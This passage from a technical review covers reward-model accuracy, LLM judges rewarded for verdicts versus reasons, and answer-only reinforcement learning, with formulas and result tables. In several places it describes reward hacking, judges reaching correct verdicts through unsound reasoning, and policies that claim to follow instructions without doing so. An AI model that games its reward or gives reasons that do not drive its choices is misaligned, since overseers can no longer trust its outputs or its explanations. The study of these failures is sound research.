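The beneficial errors involve mediocre responses. Suppose a policy writes a bad answer worth 0 in 89% of cases, a mediocre one worth 0.5 in 10%, and an excellent one worth 1 in 1%. The average reward is 0.06. Each answer's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. This rate is 0.10 × 0.44 = 0.044 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.94 = 0.0094 for the excellent one. The policy moves first towards the mediocre answer because it already writes that one more often. Once it gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, the average reward is about 0.5, and the excellent answer has a smaller advantage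 and little chance of being sampled.

Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0. The mediocre answer's logit starts to fall, and the excellent answer's rises slightly faster than before. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of policies, that attraction to mediocre responses can stall training for an arbitrarily long time. An error like this can therefore make a proxy work better than the true reward. The same reasoning applies to partial credit on checkable tasks. They found that partial credit could slow learning when the starting policy was much more likely to write partly correct answers than fully correct ones.

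They also designed accuracy measures that weight each error by its likely harm to training. In experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these measures usually predicted a trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still weak in some cases. They also have to be recalculated for each starting policy, so they can't provide a single ranking of reward models that applies to every policy.

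### Accuracy depends on which responses are compared

A reward model can rank most pairs in a test set correctly and still lead the policy to a bad response. In the earlier example of best-of-n sampling with three possible answers, the reward model gave its highest score to a bad answer that the starting policy wrote 2% of the time. Its accuracy on pairs of different answers from that policy was 92%, but it would be 33% on a test set with equal numbers of all three answers. The test set from the starting policy has poor coverage because it contains few of the responses that the optimised policy will write.

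The effect of a gap in coverage depends on how long training lasts. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently rare responses have little effect over a fixed training time, even with exact gradients, but their guarantee weakens very quickly as training gets longer. In one simple case, errors on responses with a combined starting probability of one in a million can change the final policy's probabilities by at most about one percentage point. For the same guarantee over twice the training time, the starting probability would have to be about one in 24 billion. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so the real threshold may be less strict.

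Razin and colleagues' five proxies show a coverage problem. The one trained entirely on UltraFeedback was the most accurate on UltraFeedback responses and the least accurate on the policy's own. Proxies with this pattern trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, yet a developer choosing by UltraFeedback accuracy would have picked this one.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found no consistent benefit from sampling test responses from the model they were about to optimise, so a test set need not contain only the starting policy's responses. The quality of the responses mattered more. For reinforcement learning, accuracy predicted results best when the test compared very good responses with middling ones. For best-of-n sampling, it predicted them best when the test compared middling responses with poor ones. They argue that reinforcement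 learning moves the policy further than best-of-n sampling does, so the reward model has to be accurate on responses better than those the starting policy usually writes.

### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimised a policy against the proxy and measured its gain in gold reward as a fraction of the gain from optimising the gold reward directly. The rank correlation between the proxy's accuracy and this fraction was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Proxies with similar accuracy often led to quite different results.

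If reward models made only independent, normally distributed errors, accuracy would be enough to predict how much of a higher score is real. Wen and colleagues calculate the relationship numerically, but it also has a simple exact form. With accuracy *a*, the real share is

$$k = \cos^2(\pi a)$$

which gives about 10% at an accuracy of 60%, 50% at 75% and 90% at 90%. Their best-of-n results included outliers that did not fit this relationship. With one gold reward, quality hardly fell as optimisation continued. With another, it fell clearly for nearly all the proxies, although some had accuracies similar to those in the first case. Two reward models can be wrong equally often while only one of them is wrong about the responses that optimisation selects.

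*RewardBench 2* (2025) looks at more reward models and uses task performance as the outcome, which avoids relying on a gold model.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues built a benchmark in which a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25% accuracy instead of 50%. One part also tests the gaps between scores. When a user asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are equally good answers, so the gap between their scores should be smaller than the gap separating them from wrong answers.

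Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 performance on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. In reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, low-scoring models tended to train worse policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 all produced similarly good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages, or when the reward model's training prompts differed from the policy's. In those cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training, and advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself. They recorded each policy at its best checkpoint, so their results don't show how badly it might have declined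 later.

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. Chen and colleagues trained three sizes of T5, an older language model, to write long answers to factual questions, with separate rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness. The result held for all three sizes, but the evidence is fairly weak. The reward models used to judge the policies were only 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the best ones being tested, and all the data came from one dataset. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models cause overfitting. Reward variance doesn't fully explain the result, since the most successful reward model gave more variable scores for relevance and completeness but less variable ones for factuality.

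Better benchmarks may predict more reliably how well a reward model will train a policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models match individual users' preferences, claims to correlate much more strongly than other benchmarks with both best-of-n and reinforcement-learning results. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites a finding that a reward model's weak spots predict policy performance better than its average score does. That makes sense if optimisation tends to push the policy towards those weak spots.

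### What accuracy is still good for

An inaccurate reward model is more likely to lead to reward hacking, and the risk grows with the length of training. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the less accurate proxies had their greatest advantage early in training. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy. A developer planning a short run may reasonably accept a less accurate reward model in exchange for wider gaps between scores, but this is riskier in longer training.

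Gao and colleagues also found some support for judging reward models by held-out data. They suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, even if one was larger and the other had more training data. They compared validation loss with the gold score of the best of 1,000 responses, and described the results as weak evidence for the idea.

Validation loss carries more information than accuracy because it depends on the gap between the two scores in each pair. A correctly ordered pair with scores 0.001 apart has almost the same loss as a guess, while a pair with scores 1 apart has less than half that loss. Gao's test also avoided much of the coverage problem, since the held-out pairs came from the policy that the researchers then optimised. When a developer compares public reward models by benchmark accuracy, the measure ignores the gaps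 and the pairs don't come from the policy being optimised.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used each of two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The judges had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks: 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, and 65.2% and 65.1% on PPE-Preference. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to RRM-32B more often reaching correct verdicts through unsound reasoning, but they compared only one pair of judges, which also differed in size and training.

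## Judges trained only to give the right verdict

RRM-32B often gave a correct verdict with unsound reasons, which Lai and colleagues call "spurious correctness". The standard reward for training judges does nothing to prevent this, because it depends only on the verdict.

Researchers disagree about whether judges also need to be rewarded for their reasoning. Two studies from early 2026 found that judges often reach correct verdicts through poor reasoning, and that rewarding better reasoning produced better judges. A third, from September 2026, found that rewarding verdicts alone can make a judge much better at checking reasoning, at least in mathematics.

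### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues measure how many of a human reviewer's reasons a judge produces on its own. They took 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which expert reviewers compare two responses and explain their preference. The comparisons were spread evenly over general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate, specific points and dropped vague remarks and repetitions. The researchers kept comparisons with three to seven points, and the average was 4.4.

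The judge lists its own reasons before giving a verdict. A second language model compares the two lists and scores each match from 0, for a point that the judge missed or mentioned only vaguely, to 1, for a point that it fully covered. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human point, so a single broad remark can't earn credit for several. Rationale consistency is the average share of human points that the judge recovers:

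$$\mathrm{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{|H_k|}$$

Here *N* is the number of comparisons, |*H*ₖ| is the number of human points in comparison *k*, and *S*ₖ is the total score of the best one-to-one matching. A judge that recovers three of four points in one comparison and none of three in the next has a rationale consistency of 0.375.

One prompt asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with the message "play your game in advance" and a "count limit 100". The human reviewer preferred response B, noting that A never named the product, used hashtags and went over 100 characters, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini also chose B. o3 cited the length, the missing name and the missing message, three of the reviewer's four points. o3-mini cited none of them. It praised B for its emoji, its clear labels for each advertisement and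 a heading describing them as under 100 characters, but it did not check the length. A policy trained on verdicts like these could learn to claim that it had followed an instruction instead of following it.

Across 19 models, those with higher verdict accuracy generally had higher rationale consistency. But o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's at a similar accuracy, and Gemini 3 Flash's was also well below Gemini 3 Pro's. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency.

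The measure seems repeatable. Using a different model to match the lists hardly changed the scores, and the ranking of judges was similar on 207 creative-writing comparisons with other reviewers. Neither check tests whether the human lists are complete.

Wang and colleagues call a correct verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. These experiments don't test for such a strategy. "Spurious correctness" better describes a judge that has learned to favour emoji.

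### Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts

To train better judges, Wang and colleagues multiplied the usual verdict reward by a score for the reasons:

$$R = \left(\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k\right) \times R_{\text{verdict}}$$

The part in brackets is average precision, a measure from search-engine research. For the judge's *k*th reason, *m*ₖ is 1 if it matches a human point and 0 if it doesn't, and *P*ₖ is the share of the first *k* reasons that match. This favours judges that put the important reasons first. If there are four human points and the judge's first, third and fourth reasons match, average precision is (1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/4, or 0.60. If the matches came third, fourth and fifth, it would be 0.36. Because of the multiplication, the score is zero if the verdict is wrong or if none of the reasons match.

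The researchers trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO, once with this reward and once with the verdict reward alone. They then tested the judges on RM-Bench, which measures whether a judge detects subtle errors and avoids favouring attractive style, and on JudgeBench, which has harder knowledge and reasoning questions.

| Benchmark and model | Verdict reward only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|
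| RM-Bench, 14B | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| RM-Bench, 30B | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| JudgeBench, 14B | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| JudgeBench, 30B | 75.7% | 82.0% |

The gains were uneven. On JudgeBench, the 30-billion-parameter judge improved from 76.2% to 95.2% on code but stayed at 82.1% on mathematics. The comparison also leaves out the untrained Qwen3 models, so it's unclear whether verdict-only training had made the judges better or worse.

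Both kinds of judge earned almost the same verdict reward during training. They differed on new tasks, as one would expect if the verdict-only judges had learned shortcuts that suited the training data.

The judges' rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 fell from 0.25 to 0.21 with verdict-only training and rose to 0.37 when the researchers rewarded reasons too. The rise is not very surprising, since that training rewarded nearly the same quantity on the same dataset. On creative writing, which was not part of the training, rationale consistency fell from 0.24 to 0.17 with the verdict reward and rose only to 0.25 with the combined one, so rewarding reasons mostly prevented a decline there.

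The share of the verdict-only judge's reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other also rose, from 18% to 62%. For the judge rewarded for its reasons, the share was only 0.05%. Some of that difference may come from how the researchers made the human lists. They told GPT-5 to keep only points about faults, so a judge could get a higher reward by writing criticism, whether or not it checked the responses more carefully.

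### Effects on the trained policy

Wang and colleagues then used each 30-billion-parameter judge to train a policy for 90 steps and tested the policies on Arena Hard v2. The ranges in brackets are the reported confidence intervals.

| Policy | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.6% (11.0–13.9) | 41.1% (38.8–43.3) |
| Verdict-only judge | 19.1% (17.5–20.9) | 62.0% (60.3–63.6) |
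| Judge rewarded for reasons too | 21.2% (19.6–23.4) | 69.1% (67.5–71.0) |

The verdict-only judge improved the policy a great deal, raising its creative-writing score by 21 points. Rewarding the judge's reasons added another 7 points. The difference between the two judges is clear in creative writing, but the intervals overlap on hard prompts, so the evidence there is weak.

The other early study, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, is by a different group, although its first author is also called Wang. Its method, RM-NLHF, gives a judge a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and a bonus if its main criticisms match the human reviewer's with an F1 score above 0.5. F1 combines the share of the human's points that the judge recovers with the share of the judge's points that match the human's. Unlike the multiplied reward, this one still rewards a correct verdict supported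 by bad reasons.

With the bonus, a 7-billion-parameter judge improved on all seven benchmarks, and its average rose modestly, from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, which doesn't match the seven scores beside it.) The researchers also trained policies for 100 steps against judges with and without the bonus. Four language models preferred the policy trained with the bonus judge (RM-NLHF) 52% of the time and the other policy 39% of the time, and the rest were ties. The preferred policy also wrote shorter answers.

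Neither study tracked quality over a long training run, so neither shows that better reasons delay over-optimisation. The closest evidence comes from best-of-n sampling with the RM-NLHF judges on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems. The policy solved 77.1% of the problems without selection.

| Responses per problem | Verdict-only judge | RM-NLHF judge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| 4 | 75.8% | 81.0% |
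| 8 | 75.0% | 86.0% |

Choosing from more responses with the verdict-only judge produced slightly worse programs, while doing so with the other judge produced much better ones. The decline is only two points and has no confidence interval, so it may be due to chance. On mathematics and general prompts, both judges gave better results as the number of responses rose from two to eight.

### Whether the stated reasons produce the verdict

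A judge can write good reasons and still choose a response for some other reason. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted them, because nothing rewarded it for getting the verdict right. Multiplying the reward for reasons by the reward for the verdict corrects the verdicts but doesn't check that they follow from the reasons. A judge could list all four points the human reviewer made, then pick a response because it is longer, and it would earn full marks whenever the reviewer had preferred that response.

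*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested judges for this kind of gap by changing labels on the material they were assessing and looking at how their explanations changed. The judges frequently wrote explanations to suit the label. The study covers only summarisation and reports no confidence intervals.

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) found more mixed results when it tested LLaDA, a language model that can fill in the words of a text in any order, on fact-checking. LLaDA's verdict was settled within the first few steps, before most of the justification was written, but further tests found that the verdict depended strongly on the quality of the justification. When the researchers forced a wrong verdict, LLaDA still wrote a justification for the correct answer in 44% of cases. A judge's verdict can apparently form early and still depend on its reasons, though a model that writes from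 left to right may behave differently.

Human reasons are also an imperfect standard, because reviewers don't mention every fault. In one case from Wang and colleagues, two responses described a fighting-game character called Valencia. The verdict-only judge correctly noted that one response misspelled her name as "Valcia", but it scored 0 because the reviewer had listed three other faults. A low score can therefore mean that the judge noticed different faults from the reviewer.

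But some of the verdict-only judge's reasons were wrong. In another case, a programmer asked how to stop a conversion tool from adding certain lines to a file. Both responses recommended command-line options that don't exist. The verdict-only judge praised one response for using a real option, while the judge trained with reasons identified both responses as wrong.

Policies can also exploit a reward based on their reasons. When the RM-NLHF researchers scored only the share of human points that the judge recovered, it learned to list a huge number of criticisms. They switched to F1, which penalises unmatched points. In longer runs, the judge then repeated identical criticisms, its responses became far too long and its verdicts got worse. The researchers had to instruct the model that compared the criticisms to check for repetition. Average precision may still allow some overlong lists, since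 extra reasons at the end of a list normally don't lower the score.

Human explanations are expensive, so both methods are hard to scale. RM-NLHF trains another model to predict the bonus for comparisons without a human explanation. This model's predictions got worse during training as the judge's writing changed, unless it was continually retrained on new critiques paired with human explanations. Like an ordinary reward model, it is a learned proxy that needs fresh labels as the outputs it scores change.

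*Judging the Justification* (2026) uses no human explanations. Its method, DeCert, scores a judge's reasons on whether they are sound, cover what matters and support the verdict. The third criterion directly addresses the gap between reasons and verdict. But the scores are only as reliable as the evaluator. In a test by the RM-NLHF researchers on 49 critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when asked directly whether a critique was correct, and 92% when it compared the critique's main points with a human critique. DeCert breaks the question into parts, which might help, but it gives the evaluator no human explanation to compare with.

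### Learning to check steps from verdicts alone

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, found a more favourable result for verdict-only rewards. Their method, TIPS, trains a judge of mathematical solutions. The judge reads a problem and a solution divided into steps, writes out its reasoning, marks each step as valid or invalid, and then decides whether the answer is correct. It gets a reward of 1 if that verdict is right and 0 if it's wrong. Nobody checks the step marks, but when the verdict is right, GRPO reinforces the whole response, including those marks.

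Checking the steps should help the judge reach the right verdict. One solution in the study misapplied a true rule when evaluating 0 raised to a very large positive power. It used the rule that any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1, and so gave the answer 1, but here 0 is the base, not the exponent. A judge that detects this error will reject the answer, receive the reward and become more likely to check steps in the same way.

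Fan and colleagues trained judges on only 3,200 solutions labelled as correct or incorrect, then tested them on ProcessBench, where a judge must find the first wrong step or recognise that there isn't one. The F1 score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model designed for long reasoning rose from 60.3 to 85.2. The score of a version without that design rose from 63.8 to 77.7.

The judge's improvement depended on written reasoning. When it gave only labels, its ProcessBench score rose by just 0.7 and its verdicts became less accurate. Two earlier methods also learned step scores from verdict labels, but without written reasoning. They used 197,000 solutions and scored only 45.3 and 41.5.

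Learning mathematics alone also does not explain the improvement. When Fan and colleagues trained the same starting model to solve problems instead of judging solutions, it improved on one of two competition tests, but its ProcessBench score fell from 63.8 to 62.8.

They also had two annotators with PhD-level training read the judge's feedback on 60 solutions. The judge correctly located the first error in 47 of them, and its explanation was accurate in 38 of those 47. So even in this favourable case, the judge gave a faulty explanation for about a fifth of the errors it located correctly.

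Results were weaker for agents, models that carry out tasks through many actions, such as searching for information or using software. The share of cases in which the judge found the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1% for the long-reasoning model, and from 42.5% to 45.0% for the other. A larger judge improved overall but got worse on one of the four sets of tasks. An agent may fail because it never looked something up, and then no single step is clearly wrong.

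Verdict-only training could also go wrong in mathematics. An older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly became more accurate in its verdicts, but its step checking peaked early and then declined. It had apparently learned to identify wrong solutions without locating the error. A version first trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both tasks and stayed stable. The researchers suggest stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and the judge's responses start getting shorter, which a developer can detect without step labels.

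### When a correct verdict requires checking the steps

Fan and colleagues give a lower bound on how much a judge's written reasoning must reveal about the steps:

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) \;-\; H_b(P_e) \;-\; H(D \mid Y,R)$$

*D* is whether the solution is correct, and *Y* lists which steps are valid. *R* is the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it starts to reason, and *Z* is the reasoning it then writes. The left-hand side is the information, in bits, that the reasoning adds about the steps.

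*H*(*D* | *R*) is the uncertainty about the correct verdict that remains after this first reading. *P*ₑ is the share of the judge's verdicts that are wrong. The function *H*_b gives the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability *p*:

$$H_b(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is 1 bit when *p* is 50% and 0.29 bits when *p* is 5%.

To prove the bound, suppose the first reading leaves the verdict uncertain but the judge is nearly always right in the end. Its reasoning must then have supplied the missing information, which is at least *H*(*D* | *R*) − *H*_b(*P*ₑ) by Fano's inequality. Some of this information might be about something other than the steps, but that part can't exceed *H*(*D* | *Y*, *R*), the uncertainty that would remain if the judge already knew which steps were valid. Subtracting this maximum gives the bound.

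Here are three invented cases. In each of them the judge ends up with 5% of its verdicts wrong.

| Case | Uncertain at first reading | Lost to wrong verdicts | Uncertain once the steps are known | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to guess, and the steps nearly settle it | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Style predicts the verdict 90% of the time | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Hard to guess, but the steps settle it only loosely | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.72 | None |

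In the first case, the judge can be that accurate only if it writes something informative about the steps. In the second, it can get most verdicts right from style, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. The third case resembles the agent tasks, where a judge that knows which steps were valid still has a 20% chance of misjudging the result.

The bound concerns how much a judge's verdicts reveal about the steps, which is different from how accurate they are. A judge that called every valid step invalid and every invalid step valid would reveal as much as a perfect judge. The bound also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a judge with few errors. The ProcessBench results are therefore better evidence that step checking improved than the theorem is.

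### Mathematics and preferences compared

The RM-NLHF paper compares how often flawed reasoning accompanies correct outcomes in mathematics and in preference judging. On a standard set of mathematics problems, models very rarely reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning. When models judged pairs of responses from HelpSteer3, flawed criticisms accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a specialised 7-billion-parameter judge.

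These figures probably exaggerate the contrast. The researchers checked the mathematics against a reference solution, but they counted a criticism as flawed if it wasn't similar enough to the reviewer's. A judge that made a valid point the reviewer had left out could therefore fail the test.

The number of possible outcomes can't fully explain the difference, though the researchers attribute it to that. A TIPS judge also chooses between only two verdicts, so it could be right half the time by guessing on a balanced set of solutions, yet it became much better at checking steps.

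Reliable shortcuts threaten verdict-only training more than lucky guesses do. Random guessing adds noise to the reward, but careful reasoning still earns more on average. Suppose a judge of mathematics is right 95% of the time when it checks the steps and 50% of the time when it guesses. Checking earns 0.45 more per verdict, so training should favour it. Suppose instead that a judge of preferences is right 83% of the time when it examines both responses and 80% of the time when it picks the longer and tidier one. Careful reading then earns only 0.03 more, a difference that chance variation among a handful of sampled verdicts can easily hide.

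The bound from Fan and colleagues also gives much weaker guarantees for preferences. The most accurate judges in the RM-NLHF comparison matched the HelpSteer3 label about 83% of the time. An error rate of 17% lowers the bound by 0.66 bits, leaving at most 0.34 bits even if a first reading gave no clue to the verdict. The bound also subtracts the uncertainty about how reviewers weigh the points. In the advertisement example, one reviewer chose B because A had left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. Someone who cared more about the message "play your game in advance" could have accepted all four points and still chosen A.

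On this account, verdict-only training should work best when valid reasoning nearly determines the verdict and a judge can't guess it from appearances. This is often true in mathematics, but open-ended preferences often meet neither condition. But the studies also differ in how they scored judges. Fan and colleagues scored them on locating errors in mathematical solutions, while Wang and colleagues scored them on recovering a reviewer's list. A fairer test would train the same model on both kinds of task and have people check whether its reasons were true, including any that no reviewer had mentioned.

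## Models trained only on the correctness of the final answer

When a program checks the final answer, a model can't earn the reward by padding its text or sounding confident. This is the most favourable setting for rewarding outcomes alone, and developers of reasoning models have relied on it heavily since early 2025.

### DeepSeek's reasons for using rules

The Chinese company DeepSeek popularised the approach with *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). Its researchers applied GRPO to a pretrained model without first training it to imitate example solutions. They rewarded the model, called R1-Zero, for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags. A program compared answers to mathematics problems with a key, and a compiler ran code against tests. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy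 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models, both for answers and for individual steps, because using them in large-scale training may lead to reward hacking. Retraining them would also take extra computing power and complicate training. The researchers had tried scoring steps, but found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or to label steps reliably without people.

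R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and mixed languages, which did not affect its reward for correct answers. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek added example solutions and a reward for keeping to one language. It also went back to learned reward models for open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer to check against.

### How correct answers can favour sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that a final-answer reward improves the reasoning even though nothing checks it. (They are a different group from the Wen and colleagues who studied reward-model accuracy.)

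Suppose a share *p* of the policy's responses to a problem contain sound reasoning, meaning reasoning that is both logically accurate and complete. Sound reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability α, and unsound reasoning does so with probability β. If GRPO samples a large group of responses, the average advantages are

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{unsound}] = -\,\frac{p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

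where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is greater than β, training makes sound responses more likely and unsound ones less likely.

For example, suppose that half the responses use sound reasoning, and that sound reasoning succeeds 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 30%. The average reward is 0.6, so sound responses score on average 0.3 above it and unsound ones 0.3 below. Dividing by σ (0.49) gives average advantages of about 0.61 and −0.61. A quarter of the correct answers come from unsound reasoning and get the same reward as the rest, but the average update still favours sound reasoning. If both kinds of reasoning succeeded equally often, the reward would not favour sound reasoning. If unsound reasoning succeeded more often, training would reinforce it.

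The theorem therefore depends on α being greater than β, an assumption Wen and colleagues call logical coherence. They acknowledge that the assumption can fail when a model has learned a bias that happens to produce right answers.

The proof does not depend on the meaning of "sound", so the same result holds for any property that correlates with correct answers. Wen and colleagues replace "sound" and "unsound" with "long" and "short" to explain why R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training. They suggest that the same effect may produce needlessly long reasoning on easy problems.

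Averaging over all unsound responses can also hide a shortcut that works very well. Here is an invented case in which unsound reasoning still succeeds 30% of the time overall:

| Kind of response | Share of responses | Correct answers | Reward relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50% | 90% | +0.30 |
| Unsound, confused | 40% | 12.5% | −0.48 |
| Unsound, using a shortcut | 10% | 100% | +0.40 |

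The assumption holds at first, so sound responses become more common. But the shortcut receives more reward than sound reasoning, and the confused responses gradually disappear. Eventually most of the remaining unsound responses use the shortcut, β exceeds α, and further training reduces the share of sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall as training weakens accidental links between bad reasoning and right answers. It could also rise, because training keeps unsound methods that produce right answers.

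### Counting only soundly reasoned answers

Researchers often measure a model by Pass@K, the chance that at least one of *K* sampled answers is correct. Earlier work found that a base model often catches up with its version trained by reinforcement learning when *K* is large enough. Some researchers concluded that this training only makes a model quicker to find solutions it already had.

Wen and colleagues replied that with enough attempts a base model can reach many right answers through bad reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if both its answer and its chain of thought, the written reasoning, are correct. If *D* of *G* sampled responses meet both conditions, then

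$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K}\bigg/\binom{G}{K}$$

Pass@K uses the same formula with *D* replaced by the number of correct answers. Suppose four of ten responses have the right answer but only one of those four has sound reasoning. Pass@5 is then 97.6% and CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

DAPO-Qwen-32B is a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on the correctness of final answers. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up with it on Pass@K, which requires at least one of *K* attempts to reach the correct answer. On CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the reasoning in that attempt to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every *K* up to 1,024. On one problem about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the base model reached the correct answer, 480, even though it assumed that the rhombus was a square and put the intersection of its diagonals in the wrong place.

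The advantage was less clear on two easier sets of problems and absent on Minerva, which contains many physics questions. The result also depends on a fallible checker, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that read each solution three times. The researchers reported results with one, two or all three approvals required, and checked some difficult cases by hand. Repeated readings help less if the checker makes the same mistake each time. The checker was also told to count missing steps as errors, so it could have rejected short but valid solutions from the base model.

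When the team repeated the training, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the earliest steps. But after 180 steps, the policy answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, while a substantial fraction of its reasoning was still flawed. If every response in a group is correct, they all get an advantage of zero, so the reward provides no further training signal on that question, however bad the reasoning is.

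### Whether rewarding sound work does better

In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stricter reward trains a better solver. They trained two Qwen3 base models on the same problems for 300 steps, using GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as the verifier. In one version the verifier checked only the answer, and in the other the reward was 1 only if the verifier approved both the answer and the derivation.

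| Test | 8B, answer only | 8B, answer and derivation | 14B, answer only | 14B, answer and derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 21.04% | 29.64% | 28.85% | 37.14% |
| AIME 2025 | 18.65% | 22.40% | 21.61% | 30.73% |
| SuperGPQA | 26.91% | 31.00% | 41.26% | 31.60% |
| Average of seven tests | 37.12% | 41.70% | 43.15% | 47.07% |

Checking the derivation helped on every test except SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions, where the larger model lost almost ten points. Before reinforcement learning, the averages were 17.13% and 24.79%, so the answer-only reward alone achieved about four-fifths of the total improvement. The comparison measures only final answers, with one figure per configuration and no confidence intervals. It supports checking derivations as a way to get more right answers, but doesn't directly show that the trained models reason more soundly.

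The verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, did this without being especially good at finding bad derivations. The team tested it on a benchmark, also called PRIME, of 2,530 expert-labelled solutions to university-level problems. A solution can reach the correct answer through a flawed derivation. For example, a solver might find the area of a circle of radius 2 with the formula for the circumference, 2π*r*, and get 4π, which is also the area. On solutions with this kind of flaw, GPT-OSS-120B was right only 45.92% of the time. It probably detects more of the ordinary errors, because the researchers had kept only solutions on which the model gave inconsistent verdicts over eight attempts.

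The paper's estimate that 16.98% of responses are lucky guesses seems to describe the same filtered set, not ordinary responses. The accuracy figures for flawed derivations fit a set of 429 solutions, which is 17% of the benchmark. This may help explain why lucky guesses look so much more common here than in the RM-NLHF study's mathematics problems.

### Better answers with less consistent reasoning

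Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the reasoning itself in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*. They chose chess because a program can check much of what a model writes about a position. They first trained two 8-billion-parameter models to analyse candidate moves in a fixed format, estimate the chance of winning with each, and then choose one. They then used reinforcement learning to reward either the move alone or both the move and the claims in the analysis.

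| Model and training | Best move found | Choice matches own analysis | Error in estimated win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, imitation only | 21.2% | 96.1% | 0.310 |
| Qwen3, reward for move | 53.4% | 72.1% | 0.452 |
| Qwen3, reward for move and claims | 53.6% | 97.8% | 0.218 |
| R1-Distill-Llama, imitation only | 21.5% | 97.8% | 0.346 |
| R1-Distill-Llama, reward for move | 54.1% | 31.2% | 0.732 |
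| R1-Distill-Llama, reward for move and claims | 54.5% | 98.5% | 0.286 |

Rewarding only the move made both models much better at choosing moves, but their analysis got worse. In more than two-thirds of positions, the Llama-based model chose a move other than the one it had rated highest. The Qwen model also began to repeat itself, and the average number of different moves it considered fell from 2.20 to 1.65. The reward came from a small neural network that estimated the chance of winning after each move, so it was a learned proxy, though a good one, rather than a simple check against an answer key.

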